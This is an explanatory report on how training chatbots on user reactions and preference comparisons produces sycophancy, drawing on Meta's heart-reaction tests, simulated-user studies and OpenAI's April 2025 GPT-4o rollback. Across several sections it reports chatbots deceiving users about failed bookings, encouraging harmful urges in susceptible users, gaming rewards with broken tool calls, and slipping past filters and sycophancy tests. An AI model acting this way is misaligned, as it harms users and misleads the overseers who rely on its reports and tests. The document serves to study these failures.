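The starting odds of agreement are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Training at β = 1 multiplies them by exp(0.5) = 1.65, which raises the odds to 0.71, so the model agrees 41% of the time. At β = 4 the multiplier is exp(2) = 7.39, which raises the odds to 3.17, so the model agrees 76% of the time. The annotators' preference is the same in both cases, but at β = 4 the model agrees more often than they chose agreement.

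Best-of-*N* has a similar effect without any training. The model writes *N* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example it keeps an agreeing answer whenever there is at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^*N*, or 76% for four answers and 99.7% for sixteen. Best-of-*N* uses only the order of the rewards, so a 51% preference would produce the same figures as a 62% one. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because rewards vary within each group and some agreeing answers get lower rewards than some of the others.

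### What changes with thumbs data

The formula for the trained model holds for any reward, including one based on thumbs-ups. The theorems about annotators assume comparisons between two answers, so they don't apply to single clicks. With clicks, the bias toward agreement depends on whether the reward model predicts more thumbs-ups for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. For the man trying to quit smoking, the invented predictions were 0.6 for the agreeing answer and 0.5 for the correcting one, a reward gap of 0.1.

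The effect of that gap depends on how the developer converts predictions into rewards. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the log-odds of a good rating and proves that training on single good-or-bad labels this way also limits the model's errors on pairs. On the log-odds scale, the smoker's gap is 0.41. If the starting model agreed with him 30% of the time, training at β = 4 would raise that to 39% with the plain predictions as rewards and 68% with the log-odds. The effect of a given β therefore can't be judged without knowing the scale of the rewards.

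If a developer combines several reward signals, the total gap between agreement and correction is the weighted sum of the gaps in each signal. Suppose annotators score correction 0.2 higher than agreement, while thumbs ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If the annotators' scores have a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs ratings a weight of 0.3, the total gap is −0.14 + 0.15 = 0.01, so agreement barely changes. Agreement would grow if the developer shifted a little more weight to the thumbs ratings.

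Clicks can also produce a reward gap when users don't prefer agreement. Suppose 80% of the beliefs users state are true, and a chatbot agrees with 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Then 92% of its agreeing answers are right, compared with 64% of its disagreeing ones. Even if users reward only correctness, agreeing answers will earn more thumbs-ups. A reward model that can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones will then predict more thumbs-ups for agreement whether the user's belief is true or false.

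This worry is realistic because Han and colleagues found that their reward model, trained on hearts, seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about comparisons. A dataset full of true claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

### Testing the prediction

To find out how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took general-knowledge questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user by giving the same model different hidden instructions. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

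Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar for all three reward models. The largest of these models had about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much bigger ones.

The hidden instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their verdict. Agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging, for example, and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. Not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.

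The researchers then had a different model answer the prompts and applied best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward gap had been positive and fell where it had been negative, as the theory predicts. After reinforcement learning, this second model also agreed with users' mistakes more often.

The best-of-*N* test is fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the winning answers. It mainly confirms that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It doesn't test whether biased annotators caused the gaps.

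Since the gap was negative on most prompts, training could make a chatbot much worse on some questions without changing its average agreement rate. Suppose the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 4, agreement rises to 76% in the first group and falls to about 5% in the second, so the overall rate stays at 30%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide evidence that the effect grows during training. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, using 20 pairs of grading instructions. In each pair, one version emphasized a value such as supportiveness or social harmony and the other emphasized its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250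 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

### Agreement from other sources

Preference training doesn't always make models more agreeable. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. By the end of the previous stage, in which models learn from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their later values.

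These results suggest that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in such models. They are compatible with the formula, in which training multiplies what the starting model already does and can increase or reduce it. They are also weak evidence about human raters, because AI models, not people, determined which answers counted as better for at least two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues add that stronger models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote many of the example answers. Some of the agreement could have come from those answers.

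Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenge this explanation more directly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the training data didn't favor agreement. About 6% of the preferred answers agreed with the user's view, as did about 6% of the rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

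The increase came mostly from pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. The trained model had apparently picked up a habit of the model that wrote the preferred answers, even though those answers didn't show it.

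Counting agreeing answers in the training data is not enough to predict what training will do. DPO's implied reward favored giving in to objections even though almost none of the training conversations contained objections. The same thing happened with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the method for single ratings that Williams and colleagues used. A developer therefore has to measure the reward gap on the kind of prompt that matters. If a company pools ratings of several models and users prefer the strongest one, training might also pass on that model's habits, though nobody has shown this with thumbs data.

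### Rare rewards and firm answers

The reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, because the weight exp(β*r*) grows exponentially with the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a general example, and the table illustrates it with invented numbers. The starting model again agrees 30% of the time.

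| β | Agreeing answers score 0.5, correcting ones 0 | Same, but 1% of correcting answers score 3 | Correcting answers score 0.5, agreeing ones 0, but 1% of agreeing answers score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.2% | 99% |

In the last column, the reward model gives corrections higher rewards on average, and light training makes the model more honest. Harder training makes it almost always agree, using a type of answer it originally gave three times in a thousand. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only the early stages of training, would not expect this.

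Training can also reduce agreement even when annotators choose it in most pairs. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds, and so the average reward gap, is about −0.09. Very weak training would therefore slightly reduce agreement. At β = 1, however, agreement would rise to 37%, because training removes the absurd answers and favors the rest.

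Training at low β also changes little when the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. If the model agrees 1% of the time and the gap is 0.5, training raises agreement to only 1.6% at β = 1, but to 7% at β = 4 and 36% at β = 8.

In practice the shift is slow, partly because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce. A common training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) points out that a group of answers with similar rewards contributes almost nothing to training. If a model agrees 1% of the time and writes four answers per prompt, 96% of the groups contain no agreement at all. For example, in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B, which strongly favored disagreeing with users' mistakes, changed only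 slowly over 750 steps of training that rewarded sycophancy.

A model that favors the correct answer can still be likely to abandon it when a user disagrees. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ranked questions by how strongly each model favored the correct answer. They then let the model answer and replied, "I think the answer is X," naming a wrong option. On the fifth of questions where the preference for the correct answer was strongest, OLMo-2 switched every time, and the released versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral switched nearly every time. Qwen2.5 switched on about a quarter. In the formula, *p* is the chance that the model agrees after the user has objected, so a high score on a knowledge test offers limited protection against switching.

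### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can cancel the effect by lowering the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − λ*A*

In the example, agreeing answers then have a reward of 0.5 − λ, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β(0.5 − λ)). With λ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 and agreement stays at 30%, whatever the pressure. In general, the penalty that holds agreement at its starting level is

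λ = (1/β) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if that is negative. When a few answers have extreme rewards, λ depends on β. In the last column of the table, the model needs no penalty at β = 1 but one of about 1.35 at β = 4.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the mildest correction that works. Of all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest, in KL divergence, to the model that uncorrected training would have produced. Since a separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, they also derive a single λ that holds agreement steady on average. They didn't test either version, so it is unknown how much of the benefit of preference training survives. The penalty only stops agreement from growing, so a model that agreed 30% of the time before training will still do so afterward.

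Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input) to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward. They then asked a chatbot for feedback on poems, claiming in some prompts to like the poem and in others to dislike it, and measured how much this changed the feedback.

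When UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely. With a penalty for sycophancy, the feedback followed the user's opinion less as the number of answers grew. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman suggest this may be because Starling-RM learned only from AI-generated preferences, or because it was too small to learn to favor sycophancy. The result fits the theory, in which whether selection increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the reward model.

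The hard part is detecting agreement only when the user's belief is false. When Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe only on matters of opinion, it learned to flag any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They had to add examples in which the user was plainly right or wrong. If a model agrees with a true statement 90% of the time and the reward is otherwise neutral, penalizing that agreement by 0.5 at β = 4 cuts the rate to 55%.

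A detector can also miss agreement, especially when an answer only implies it or leaves out the facts on the other side. Suppose it misses a fifth of the agreeing answers in the example. With λ = 0.5 and β = 4, training shifts the model towards these undetected answers, which aren't penalized. Total agreement rises from 30% to 49%, but detected agreement falls from 24% to 17%, so a developer who relied on the detector would conclude that the penalty had worked.

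## What models learn when trained on user reactions

The reward gap predicts how training will change a feature that someone has thought to measure, such as agreement. But users react to many features, and a developer may discover some of them only by training a model and reading what it writes. Han and colleagues did this at Meta with hearts from real users, while Williams and colleagues used simulated users, which let them study advice that would have been unethical to test on real people.

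### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. To choose between these signals, Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later, controlling for differences such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart, or one extra heart for someone who had sent ten messages, was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs.

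Meta took this as evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction, but people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. Coming back also doesn't prove that the advice was good, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

Meta's reward model predicted hearts well. On 5,000 conversations from after the training data ended, it would score a randomly chosen message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. The researchers also ran ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average scores for these versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would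 help Meta tell before a release whether a new version is likely to get more hearts or fewer.

Single reactions also seem to train a reward model nearly as well as comparisons do. The researchers took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. The labels still came from people who had compared both answers, so the experiment tested only the label format and not who clicks or why.

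### Three versions in a live test

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, and randomly assigned users to them.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
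| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With the largest weight, the chatbot got about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% figure is less certain because its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

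Meta reports the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These figures are changes in the score of a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, not results from the live test. The percentages mean little because such a score has no natural zero, but the differences in score are easier to interpret. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the new version's answer to the old one's about 44% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means about 48%. Hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so the researchers attribute the loss mainly to the goals having to share a limited amount of training.

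Training the chatbot to earn hearts conflicted with safety because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. As a result, the reward model sometimes penalized good refusals. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Answers changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People also gave hearts to factual answers that they seemed to think were correct, so the hearts may have contained some information about accuracy. The reward model had trouble with factual accuracy, so it apparently learned little of this information. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

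### Why farewells earned hearts

The two versions trained on hearts also said goodbye too often. In one high-scoring reply, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions also ended answers with a question about half as often as the version trained without hearts.

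Training on heart reactions made farewells more common, even when the user wasn't leaving. Han and colleagues found the reason in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation they enjoyed, so the good conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart. A reward model learns only that the two go together.

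Farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would bring only about 2% more hearts. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, probably in tone. If a developer removed the farewells, those other changes would remain, and they are harder to notice.

The researchers suggest counting the heart score only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, so that a farewell would earn a reward only when it made sense. The rule would be less effective against pleasing falsehoods, because annotators might miss them too. Meta didn't report whether people who used the more cheerful versions came back more often, though retention was its main reason for trusting hearts.

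A user's next message can contain more information than a heart. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on such messages by giving each word of an answer a score:

score = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

Training makes words with negative scores less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, wanting only a yes or no, and complains when the chatbot answers with a full sentence. Given the complaint, the model assigns lower probabilities to the unnecessary words. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures, although the smaller Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at hard math and coding questions.

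This method depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly. If a user objects to a correct answer and the model would give in, training could make the correct answer less likely. None of the benchmarks tests for this.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on these conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

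| Setting | What the chatbot learned | Average rating before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Users confide a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Users want a booking, but the booking tool fails | To say that the booking succeeded, or talk users out of it | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Users are unsure whether to do something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Users ask loaded political questions | To agree, however extreme the view | 6.8 → 9.6 |

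In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug, and the trained chatbot suggested taking a little break. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme in later rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these experiments, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful behavior with their ratings. This is unrealistic for people who confide a harmful urge, since many would want help resisting it. The researchers therefore repeated that setting with only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they rewarded encouragement of the urge, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user's background and character.

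The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the susceptible users and ordinary advice to everyone else. For example, a restaurant owner said he had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. If the notes about him described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot helped him look for the causes of his anger. If they described him as believing its advice was infallible, it told him his staff and family were weak and he should yell at them more.

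The chatbot earned better ratings by targeting susceptible users than by treating everyone alike. When it was trained only on susceptible users, its average rating from the others fell from 6.8 to 1.4. When it was trained on a mix of both groups, its average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 among susceptible users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the rest. If 2% of users were susceptible, a company that looked only at average ratings would see a modest improvement, from 6.74 to 7.13, and only about a ninth of that increase would come from the people who got harmful advice.

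The notes for susceptible users practically called them gullible, so the researchers tested whether targeting depended on such obvious clues. They used groups in which half the users were susceptible. When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster. With subtler clues, it made more mistakes. In two of these tests, it responded harmfully to about 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

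### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behavior by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the conversations about harmful urges, the filter removed much of the openly harmful advice, but the chatbot could still learn from the remaining borderline cases to encourage users.

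In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all instead. One user who wanted a film festival pass had wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the failure. The filter often missed this kind of steering, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

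The researchers then ran two sycophancy tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. One measures how much a user's opinion changes the model's quiz answers, and the other measures how much it changes the model's feedback on a piece of work. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Training | Quiz answers | Feedback on work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Harmful urges, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 |
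| Harmful urges, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Harmful urges, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The quiz test partly detected the change when every user rewarded agreement. Neither test detected it in the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, probably because nothing in the tests resembles those users' notes. The chatbot trained with safety examples scored better than the original model, even though it still gave bad advice about harmful urges. Good results on standard tests could therefore reassure a developer about a model that had got worse.

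### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they don't claim to measure how often such behavior would occur in practice. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real people reward harmful answers in some situations. This assumption is modest because people reward endorsement and often can't tell when a chatbot has failed.

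Other parts of the design made the harmful behavior easier to learn than it would be in a real product. The booking tool always failed, so the chatbot never had a successful booking to report. Users who took the harmful action they were considering always had a good experience. The susceptible users also always rewarded the same behavior, while real people vary from day to day.

Real ratings are scarce as well. 2% of users would account for about 20,000 of a million conversations. If users rated one conversation in a hundred, those 20,000 would yield 200 ratings, spread over many topics. A company would also normally combine the ratings with other reward signals, as Meta did.

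Meta's model became cheerful, and nothing in the published results suggests that it became dangerous. But the researchers checked for changes mostly by reading examples and measuring positive sentiment, which could easily miss bad advice to a small group of users. Heart reactions also increased most in emotional conversations, where such advice would do the most harm.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but companion apps also attract lonely people and may have weaker safety training, so training on feedback may not be the cause.

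### Learning what the grader wants

What a model learns in one setting can carry over to others. The chatbot trained to advise undecided users also lied consistently about bookings, although its training included no bookings. It is unclear whether training teaches models separate tricks or something more general, such as finding out what earns a reward and doing it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for a general habit of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The researchers then put each copy in a situation where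 it could finish a task only by breaking a promise.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferred style more often when, according to the documents, users preferred a different one.

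The grader in these experiments was an automated process that scores code, not a user, so the results are evidence about reinforcement learning in general. If a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups developed the same habit, it might seek thumbs-ups against the user's interests, but the experiments didn't test this.

### When each model produces the next ratings

Meta's experiment had one round of training on hearts. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, each new version of the chatbot produced the conversations for the next round of ratings. Some companies now run such a loop with real users. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, described its loop in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The company collects users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, trains on them, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

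In an A/B test, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But a summary on daily.dev says the model also learned to cheat by making broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing code.

Cursor prefers fresh data partly because older data makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. For example, if Meta's chatbot said goodbye in every message, a farewell would no longer be a sign of a pleasant conversation, and users would probably stop rewarding it. Training on the next round of ratings would then correct the mistake.

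Agreement could instead reinforce itself. A chatbot that tells people they are right makes them more certain and more willing to come back, so the next ratings may come from people who expect even more agreement. Hardt (2026) draws a similar contrast between predictions in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. A traffic forecast can make itself wrong because drivers crowd onto the recommended route, while a recommendation can make itself come true because people click on whatever the site ranks highly.

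### Stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of models that change the data they learn from. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce when that model is in use. For a chatbot, *D*(θ) would be the conversations and ratings of its users. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that do best on the current model's data:

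θ_next = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θ_now)

The loss measures how badly a model does. A model is stable if it has a lower loss than any alternative on the data it produces. Retraining it on that data returns the same model.

A stable model can still be a bad one, even by the company's own measure. Suppose that a chatbot gives an amount of detail *d* between 0 and 1, that users want an amount *z*, and that their average rating is

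*dz* − *d*²/2.

For any fixed *z*, the best choice is *d* = *z*. But suppose users get used to what they receive, so that *z* is always 0.75 times the current *d*.

At *d* = 1, users want 0.75 and the average rating is 0.25. The company retrains on this data and reduces *d* to 0.75, which would raise the rating to 0.28 if users still wanted 0.75. But they come to want only 0.56, so the rating falls to 0.14. Each further round lowers it again. The loop approaches its only stable point, *d* = 0, where users want no detail, the chatbot gives none, and the rating is 0, the lowest of all.

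The example adapts a proof by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be the worst one available. They compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense outside it.

A company could avoid this trap by choosing the model that does best after people have adapted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model optimal, and they use a coin whose bias shifts towards a model's prediction to show how an optimal model differs from a stable one. Suppose the chance of heads exceeds one half by 0.2 plus a fifth of the excess the model predicts. Retraining settles on the stable model, which accurately predicts an excess of 0.25. The optimal model predicts 0.33, which is too high, but the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Similarly, a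 chatbot that was optimal for ratings could earn higher ones by making its users easier to please.

Retraining may never reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly and the loss function has a suitable shape, roughly that of a smooth bowl. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stability isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. Training a large language model doesn't meet the condition on shape, so a company can't use the theorem to predict where its chatbot will end up.

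Hardt offers a more hopeful result. In the simplest version, the outcome that a model tries to predict has a part *s* that the model can't influence, plus *k* times the model's current prediction *x*. With a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining gives

*x*_next = (*s* + *kx*) / (1 + δ).

If *k* is 1.5 and there is no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, each round multiplies their distance from the stable point by 0.75, and they settle at *s*/(1 + δ − *k*) = 2*s*. A large enough penalty therefore makes the predictions proportional to *s*, however strong the model's influence. If *s* were the quality of an answer, a reward model retrained on users' ratings would eventually rank answers by quality.

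This depends on the influence being equally strong for all answers. Without a penalty, an answer with a quality of 1 that users judge independently (*k* = 0) gets a predicted rating of 1. An answer with a quality of 0.8 and a *k* of 0.5 gets 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6, so the worse answer ranks higher.

The part of a rating that the model can't influence can reflect any taste users had before they met the chatbot, not just the quality of the answer. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, simulated users gave ratings by fixed rules, which included the susceptible users' desire for encouragement. Each round of retraining moved the chatbot closer to satisfying that desire.

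## OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' clicks. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show the effect of clicks alone, as Meta's A/B test did. It is more useful as a record of how a company decided to release such a model.

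### Launch and rollback

The dates below come from the fuller explanation OpenAI published on May 2, the company's *Model Release Notes*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 27 | OpenAI releases the previous version of GPT-4o |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI rolls out the update over two days |
| April 27 | Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the sycophancy |
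| April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| April 29 | Free users have the earlier version, and paying users are due to get it later that day; OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes its fuller explanation |

In its April 25 release note, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and math, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. It didn't mention its new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

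Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential," according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The user had asked for an assessment, so the flattery affected the substance of the answer as well as its tone. OpenAI also described more serious behavior, in which the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, but it gave no figures for how often this happened.

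The new system prompt could only reduce the problem. The update was a new set of model weights, as the newsletter Interconnects pointed out, so OpenAI had to replace the model to undo what training had changed.

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, names one from November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries name the one from late March, known inside the company as GG. The March version is more likely, since OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to the previous version, and its release notes list no other update between GG and the April one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates, which would include GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

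### What OpenAI attributed to clicks

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them in one model. In its May 2 post, OpenAI named three of the changes in this update: better use of user feedback, better use of memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

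One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. It didn't explain what the fresher data had done or what the primary signal measured.

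OpenAI didn't claim that thumbs ratings alone had made GPT-4o sycophantic, but some press accounts were less careful. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) traced the problem to the thumbs buttons without mentioning the other changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams identified "the culprit" as training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Staff may have concluded this at the time, but it is a stronger claim than the one OpenAI published three days after its first post.

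The first post was closer to the newspaper's version. OpenAI wrote there that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. The second post described the reward signal based on clicks as new in this update. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had been collecting clicks for a couple of years.

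The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had earlier used clicks in some other way, such as choosing training examples, and first used them as a direct reward in April. An OpenAI release note from August 2024 fits this reading. In it, the company announced an update that users tended to prefer in experiments, said it couldn't yet explain exactly how the answers differed, and mentioned trying out research methods based on user feedback. But OpenAI hasn't explained how the two posts fit together. This matters because, if clicks had already shaped the March version, comparing it with the April version wouldn't show what training on clicks does.

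### Why the launch tests missed it

OpenAI's Model Spec told models "don't be sycophantic," as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

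The tests that OpenAI did run measured other things. Its offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of prompts to a model, covered math, coding, chat and personality, and the update generally did well on them. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also included questions about suicide and health, but a model that encourages an ordinary user's bad decision could pass most of the safety tests. OpenAI also measured made-up facts and deception, but mainly to track overall progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

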